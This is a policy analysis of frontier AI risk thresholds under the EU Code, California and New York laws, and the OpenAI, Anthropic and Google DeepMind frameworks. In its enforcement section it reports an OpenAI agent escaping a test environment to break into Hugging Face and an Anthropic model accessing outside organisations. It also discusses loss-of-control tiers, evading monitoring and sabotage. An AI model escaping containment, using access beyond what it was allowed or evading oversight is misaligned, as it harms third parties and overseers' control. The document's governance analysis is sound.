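The rule about an unreached tier ensures that a company always has a tier defined above the ones its models have reached. Suppose a company has a single weapons tier, set at significant help for novices, and can no longer rule out that its new model has reached it. To comply, the company would have to define a higher tier, outline the safeguards that tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches it. This improves on Anthropic's first policy, which promised to define the next level later.

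Under the Code, each company sets its own tiers and has to justify why they keep the risk acceptable. It also has to add a safety margin for improvements after testing, for testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for users who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't fix the size of this margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model it has already released.

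Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report contains most of what a safety case would, though it isn't called one. It must also include the test results, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the company to present only favorable ones.

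For protection against theft, the Code describes non-state attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. It has no comparable description of the person who might use the model to get a weapon, so signatories can still choose their own definition of a novice and their own baseline. In the invented comparison of four company policies, those choices could change the conclusion about the same model.

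### What the Commission can enforce

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For refusing information or access, the limit is 1% or €7.5 million.

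According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its first choice remains "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and its formal powers are for cases where these are not sufficient. For signatories, the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code. Signing therefore has practical consequences, although the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

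Outside review of a justification depends on independent experts being available. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small and the pool of independent evaluators as even smaller. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and pointed out that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

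The first test of these powers concerns models acting on their own. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

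The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents, while people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signatories have promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The legal dispute matters for every threshold in this field because a model first reaches a dangerous level of ability before release, inside the company that trains it. If these lawyers are right, the regulator's legal powers may not extend to that period.

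### California makes the company's own thresholds binding

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Under its definition, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and a frontier model would play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

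- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's weapons clause specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it. Under most company thresholds, a model that teaches a student is more worrying than one that saves a trained virologist some time. Under SB 53, either could count if the help is at expert level and the harm is foreseeable. Like most company policies, the clause covers creating and releasing a weapon but not obtaining one.

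The law also sets a kind of baseline by excluding harm from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, although Microsoft's and Meta's policies allow roughly that comparison. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not exempt help such as a year of troubleshooting, which nobody can look up on a website.

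The second clause covers planning, but only when the model acts alone. If a model directed every step of a theft and a person carried them out, a court would have to decide whether that person's role counted as meaningful oversight. The autonomy thresholds of 2023 had the same gap.

SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law doesn't set the thresholds. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A false or misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

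This gives a company a reason to be vague. If it promises to add safeguards when a model scores 45% on a named test, then releases a model without those safeguards after it scored 50%, the attorney general can easily show that it broke its promise. A promise to act on "meaningful" uplift is harder to enforce, because the attorney general has to argue about what "meaningful" means. A company can also change its thresholds, even to weaken them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

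Nobody outside the company has to check the tests either. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted law instead requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU may find such internal use hard to regulate.

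### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But it was narrower than California's law in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

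The final text of New York's law adopts California's approach. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the amended definition of catastrophic risk, which uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and also covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons. As in California, large developers publish their own safety frameworks. The two laws differ in supervision. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and New York requires large developers to register with a new state office. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

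That office opened registration on 10 November 2026. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

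Incident reports come too late to serve as thresholds, because most of the reportable events in these laws involve someone's death or injury. A company that discovers in testing that its model can help a novice build a weapon has no incident to report. In California, the public would learn of the finding from the summary the company publishes when it releases the model, and the company may redact that summary to protect public safety or trade secrets.

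### How OpenAI turned the laws into tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and EU requirements. The framework takes its risk categories from the EU Code and its definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from California law. Each main category has three tiers. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and said the new framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

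| Tier | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks of many steps, below the level of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Enables people with a basic relevant technical background to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, and reliably evades detection |
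| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

The second and third CBRN tiers match the High and Critical levels of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The framework covers harm to thousands of people, while the legal definition starts at a small fraction of that number. The capability thresholds stayed the same even though the harm they are supposed to prevent changed.

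OpenAI could plausibly argue that Tier 2 didn't need to change, because its threshold, a model able to help novices make a known chemical weapon, already covers an attack that kills 60 people. The argument is weaker for Tier 1, where a model may give minor help to experts, because a small improvement in an expert's chances might matter much more when the limit is 50 deaths than when it is thousands. If OpenAI had derived its tiers from a limit on harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, it should have revised at least one tier after such a large change in the limit, or explained why it didn't.

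In 2025 OpenAI had left Long-range Autonomy without a threshold. The new loss-of-control tiers are close to a planning scale, running from tasks of many steps to extended independent work on complex projects. But each of the upper tiers also requires stealth, so a model that ran month-long projects as well as any expert and made no effort to hide anything would apparently stay in Tier 1. That is defensible for loss of control, since a model that hides nothing is easier to stop, but the tiers don't cover a person who uses the model's planning for a weapons project.

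OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement risks, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's demand for measurable tiers. OpenAI chooses in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but it doesn't publish them here, and it bases the final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is the right approach for a safety margin.

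Two omissions are clearer. The CBRN category covers nuclear and radiological weapons in name, but the upper tiers mention only chemical and biological threats, for the reasons OpenAI gave in 2025. Harmful manipulation has no defined tiers, although it is one of the four risks for which the Code allows no substitute. The public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office more. If it hasn't, the AI Office will have to decide whether it is a breach to state honestly that nobody knows how to measure something.

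### Governments that rely on agreement

Elsewhere, governments test models or publish guidance without setting thresholds that companies must follow. The EU Code's chairs admired the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". In 2025, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. In China, a national standards committee issued version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. This non-binding guidance lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI.

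The most prominent federal step of late 2026, the White House Accord on Superintelligence, was also voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed it in October. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi (2026) objects in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that the accord leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

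Panjabi bases his alternative on a night in 2023, when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to alert the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency, and hospital data showed no unusual number of cases. He wants similar triggers for AI, each tied to an action. One is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement, and he pairs it with independent testing before release. Another is an order for a dangerous genetic sequence designed by an AI system, and he pairs it with ways to trace such designs.

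The strongest part of this proposal is agreeing on the action in advance. Its triggers are weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's practice in one respect, because they require evidence that something has gone wrong, whereas the companies added safeguards when they could no longer rule that out. Officials can also track bird flu through hospital counts, but they would have much less evidence of someone quietly learning laboratory skills from a chatbot.

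### Who decides, who checks and who pays

| Rule | Who sets the level | Who checks it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | The AI Office, from the company's report and if necessary its own tests | Required safeguards, restriction or recall, and a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
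| California, SB 53 | The company | No regular outside check; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company | A state office receives registrations and incident reports; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | The company | Internal monitors, independent assessors and the board | No legal penalty, since it is voluntary |

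California and the EU differ in what their regulators can review, despite the similar entries in the second column. California's attorney general can ask whether a company kept to its threshold. The EU's AI Office can also ask whether the threshold was good enough, because the Code requires the company to justify it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The EU's power to withdraw a model may matter more than either fine, since a company in a close race might be willing to pay $1 million to release a month earlier.

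### Should the law contain a number?

Legislators have written into law how severe a harm must be, using figures of 50 people and $1 billion that do not go out of date as models improve. They have not specified how likely the harm must be, which a complete risk threshold would also require. Under SB 53, a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing 50 people might mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million a year.

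The case for writing numerical thresholds into law is mainly about timing and fairness. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that companies should decide which abilities are unacceptable before a model exists, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. A numerical threshold serves that purpose better than a qualitative description. It would also hold every company to the same standard, set by elected legislators instead of the companies.

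However, a numerical limit based on a test can become outdated quickly. SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to taking effect. At the pace reported in November 2026, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, and over two years the growth would be about a hundredfold. A 16-hour limit that looked cautious when drafted might apply to every model on sale by the time a case reached court. With weapons tests, the problem is instead that nobody knows which score to write into the law.

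Legislators, who have already fixed the severity of harm, could avoid much of this by also requiring each company to tell a regulator which test scores it will use as thresholds before it tests a model. The regulator would need the power to reject lenient scores, or companies would have an incentive to file them. The EU is closest to this arrangement because it already requires companies to set measurable tiers and justify them, and the AI Office can issue guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law. The AI Office would still have to be willing to reject a company's scores.

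### Training compute as a stand-in

Governments do use a number, the amount of computation used in training, to decide which companies these rules cover. Biden's executive order, since revoked, did the same. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York cover models above 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's rules for the most advanced models but isn't a frontier model under either state's law.

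Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can know before training starts whether a model will cross one, and an outsider can estimate it. SB 53 includes both points in a yearly review of its definitions, the first of which is due by January 2027. Tests of dangerous ability have neither advantage, because testers need a finished model and considerable judgement. Compute works well for deciding which developers to ask for a safety framework, a use the Frontier Model Forum had recommended when it called compute a first filter.

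The threshold of 10²⁵ operations works less well as time passes. The Code's chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only five to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it, let companies contest the presumption quickly, and explore thresholds based on capability.

The opposite error, failing to cover a dangerous model, is worse. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented rate). A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. California's law would no longer apply to it, although it could help someone build a weapon just as well. Improvements in long-horizon planning can go undetected by a computation threshold even sooner, because a better scaffold lengthens a model's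 plans without further training.

The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, explains that the Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's definition includes a compute threshold, so its law doesn't cover models below it, however dangerous they are. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

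SB 53 does not cover specialised biological tools of any size, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. Biden's order had set a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes an "if-then" framework that does not rely on compute. The researchers found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. Their framework links particular hazardous capabilities to policy responses, including steps that governments can take before a tool reaches the threshold. Companies adopted the same structure for their own models in 2023, but here policymakers would apply it to a whole class of tools. Someone would also have to do the testing,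 and a university group that releases a biological tool is unlikely to have the safety staff of a company with $500 million in revenue.

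## February to July 2026: Anthropic and Google revise what a threshold triggers

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that reaching a capability threshold no longer commits the company to stop until stronger safeguards are ready. The policy remains voluntary because Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Google DeepMind revised its own framework in April, adding lower thresholds and more detail on how it decides that a risk is acceptable.

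### Plans and recommendations

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Apart from an escape clause, the commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

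The policy now has two lists of measures for each threshold. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it says it can't commit to alone. Four smaller revisions followed. The last, version 3.4 of 8 July, has four thresholds and was still current in early December.

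| Threshold | What a model or system must be able to do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
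| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing such weapons | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
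| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Security research, full logs of internal AI development, alignment assessments, stronger tests of safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review | Argue that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

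Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI. It doesn't say so for novel weapons, and for automated research it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique, the commentator thezvi argues that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep people safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

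Anthropic's thresholds no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic did not explain this change, whereas OpenAI explained at some length why it dropped its thresholds for these weapons in 2025. They suggest that Anthropic may now think the weapons unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has also changed what it means by "catastrophic". In 2023 the word meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the examples in version 3.4 are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would have met the 2023 definition but might not count as catastrophic under version 3.4.

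### Strong arguments and Risk Reports

In its first policy, Anthropic promised a fixed list of protections for each AI Safety Level (ASL), although it never fully defined ASL-4. It now uses the levels only to describe protections already in place. Anthropic found a list of specific controls "overly rigid" for more capable models and instead asks developers for something close to a safety case: a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely.

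In aviation or nuclear power, however, a regulator can reject the argument. thezvi asks who would do that here, and assumes that Anthropic will judge its own arguments. thezvi adds that even a reader who trusts Anthropic to do this fairly may not want xAI or Meta to judge theirs. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

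Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In it, Anthropic describes the threat models, test results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports resemble what Redwood Research had recommended in place of safety cases, because they are meant to describe the risk, whatever it turns out to be.

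Anthropic can release a model without first publishing a Risk Report. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to do so after recognising those risks. thezvi considers the lack of a pre-release check the most important omission in the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees an advantage in it, because staff can write more honestly when a bad finding doesn't automatically block anything. Both points are reasonable, but even an honest report can't prevent harm from a release if it is published afterwards.

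Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public report so heavily that readers can't properly assess it. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has also been able to request one. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

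The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to become as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Evidently, a goal can produce useful work even without a threat to stop training if it is missed. But Anthropic chose a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching, and it judged its own success.

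### The novel-weapons threshold, three times over

Anthropic has used three successive definitions of its upper weapons threshold since March 2025. Version 3.1 kept the wording of 3.0, and version 3.3 introduced the current definition on 26 May 2026.

| | CBRN-4 (2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
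| How much help | "Substantially" uplifts development, for example by speeding it up | "Significantly" helps | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| How harmful the weapon could be | Not stated | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The revision of version 3.0 extended the threshold to less harmful weapons but required more help from the model. For example, a hypothetical model might halve the time a state-backed team needs to develop a weapon far more harmful than COVID-19, while the team must still recruit a leading specialist. This model would cross the threshold in version 3.0 but not the current one. A second model that let the team do without the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross the current threshold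 but not the one in version 3.0. Both models would cross CBRN-4.

Leniency about the help matters more for Anthropic's current models, which may already resemble the first hypothetical model. The new wording may "better track the threat model of concern", as Anthropic said, but it also moved the threshold further from those current models.

The current definition is at least easier to turn into a test, because testers can ask whether a team with the model could finish a job that would otherwise need a particular kind of expert, rather than decide what "significantly" means. They would still need an equally hard but harmless project that only a few hundred people in the world could lead, and the project might take years.

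### What is left of long-horizon planning

Version 2.2 had kept the checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours, but version 3.4 specifies no task length. thezvi reads the change as an admission that the models now have full autonomy, so Anthropic no longer learns anything from testing for it.

Planning still appears mainly in the threshold for misaligned AI, which applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic calls this a "capability or usage threshold" because access and reliance count as well as ability. A model that could plan for months would stay below the threshold if it had no access to anything important. The threshold might still cover a much weaker planner that the company let help train its successor.

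Taking access into account makes sense for sabotage, because a model can only damage what it can reach. But the policy doesn't specify the length of plan that a "moderate" capacity involves, and like the earlier autonomy thresholds, this one doesn't cover a person who uses a model to plan a weapons project. The current wording for novel weapons helps with that case because it depends on whether a team could complete the whole project with the model, so both planning help and technical knowledge would count.

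Anthropic's arguments for safety also still depend partly on its models being poor at planning. In its first Risk Report, from February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit serious sabotage. According to thezvi's summary, its reasons included that the model had not been trained on "ultra-long-horizon" tasks that might reward seeking power, was unreliable on complex tasks, and had only limited success at hiding what it was doing. thezvi found this convincing for Opus 4.6, but warned that the strongest evidence was the model's lack of ability, which wouldn't last. In the August report, Anthropic still began its argument by claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

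### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic also had trouble defining its threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. If a normal year's improvements in computing power and methods are together worth a ninefold increase in computation, a year at double the rate is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

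A second problem was what to compare the new rate with. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. This would count as the doubling that version 3.1 described, because progress would be twice as fast as without the tools. Version 3.4 rules this case out by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

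### Google DeepMind's lower tier

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. Its Critical Capability Levels still mark the point at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

One of the new levels, for CBRN weapons, has the same attackers and baseline as the critical level and differs only in the scale of the possible attack, which is "significant" rather than "severe". As an invented example, if "significant" began at 100 deaths and "severe" at 10,000, a model that helped with an attack able to kill 500 people would reach the new level but not the critical one, which was the only CBRN level in the previous version. Google DeepMind publishes no figures for either word, so outsiders can't tell how much the new level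 adds.

The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it is good enough at reasoning about how to achieve a goal, learning about its surroundings and getting past basic oversight that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. A model can therefore reach the level while the company is still uncertain, as it can under Anthropic's practice for weapons. Planning contributes to this kind of reasoning, and Google DeepMind also lists "agency" among the general abilities it has to evaluate, but the framework has no separate level for either and no longer includes the 2024 autonomy level.

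The framework also sets out when Google DeepMind accepts a risk.

| What the model has reached | When the company accepts the risk | Is a safety case required? |
|---|---|---|
| No level | Without further conditions | No |
| The tracked level for CBRN | Safeguards reduce the remaining risk of an external release to an acceptable level, and the model's files are secure enough | No, an assessment of the remaining risk is enough |
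| A critical level for CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation | The same conditions | Yes |
| The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | The files are secure enough, and either safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable or the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies required | No, an assessment of the remaining risk is enough |
| A critical level for machine-learning research | Safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and the files are secure enough | Yes |

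For stealth and machine-learning research, the condition about safeguards also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as building its security systems. The company can train a model further without meeting any of the conditions about safeguards. Google DeepMind can also skip the full capability assessment for a small private release, for example to trusted testers, if it would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a level.

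The first row amounts to an inability argument, in which Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model below every level because the model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This argument depends on tests that can catch combinations of abilities, such as moderate weapons knowledge with strong planning.

In the other rows, the company judges whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. But unlike Anthropic, it still promises a safety case at its critical levels, and its governance staff must approve that case before an external release.

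### When every company points to the others

Both policies allow a company to consider marginal risk. In a hypothetical example where every company does this, four companies have equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, and the yearly chance of a successful attack depends on how many of the four models are available.

| Poorly protected models available | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
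|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.46% |
| 3 | 0.49% |
| 4 | 0.50% |

An attacker who already has one such model gains little from another. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the chance only from 0.50% to 0.49%, so its marginal risk is 0.01 percentage points. The four marginal risks add up to 0.04 points, but the four models together have added 0.40 points, so the companies' figures leave out nine-tenths of the added risk.

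Google DeepMind's framework treats the marginal risk from a release as "likely low" if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. All four companies could use that reasoning to help justify releasing their models. It is only one factor among several, and Google DeepMind doesn't list it when judging safeguards for stealth or machine-learning research. That exclusion is sensible because a rival's untrustworthy model doesn't make one's own safer to use. For security, however, the company can treat its protection as adequate at any of these levels if it matches the protection others give similar models, so four companies with equally poor security would all meet the standard.

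Anthropic has to disclose more. Its Risk Reports must give the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk, so a reader would see the 0.50%. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on its marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Four companies could all follow these rules and still release all four models.

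The first company to release a model can't use the same excuse, because its release raises the chance from 0.10% to 0.40%. Anthropic promises to delay models at the automated-research threshold, but only if it is clearly in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That promise wouldn't apply if a rival were three months behind. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them have strong protections. thezvi points out that neither promise covers a strong competitor with weaker safeguards, and considers that the most likely situation.

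Each company could instead calculate what its model would add if the other three were well protected. All four would then report 0.30 points, which is much harder to dismiss. But if one company alone withdrew its model, the risk would still fall by only 0.01 points, so Anthropic is right that acting alone can achieve little. By the same arithmetic, a company could justify not protecting its model at all, but Anthropic doesn't accept that conclusion, since it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do.

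### Broken promises or honest revision?

Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by its experience with thresholds. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Neither quick biology tests nor the laboratory trial it had supported settled how dangerous its models were, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial finished. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the danger, others had little reason to do the same.

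The higher levels of the old policy might also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky argues that binding commitments are risky because nobody knows enough to choose them well years in advance. He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, which put staff under pressure to find that it hadn't. If that is right, Anthropic should be more willing to declare thresholds crossed now that the consequences are smaller. There is some evidence for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*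 (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. But Anthropic had also rewritten the novel-weapons threshold in May, when its models may have been close to the old one.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended the policy that year, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi argues that people made important decisions, including whether to support Anthropic, because they believed the policy was binding.

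Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the clause covered an "extreme emergency" in the first version, and the second version broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Under both versions, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and weaken them only if others fell short. It now starts with weaker plans for future models, and its promises to do more depend mainly on competitors doing more or on Anthropic having a clear lead.

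The critics have the stronger case that Anthropic made a promise. A company that says it may change a commitment has still made one, and Anthropic benefited from people believing it. The critics agree less about whether Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he also wanted the company to stop scaling its models and campaign for a pause. thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later.

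Williams and Freund also began with a negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when it became inconvenient, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because the Risk Reports cover internal models. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open.

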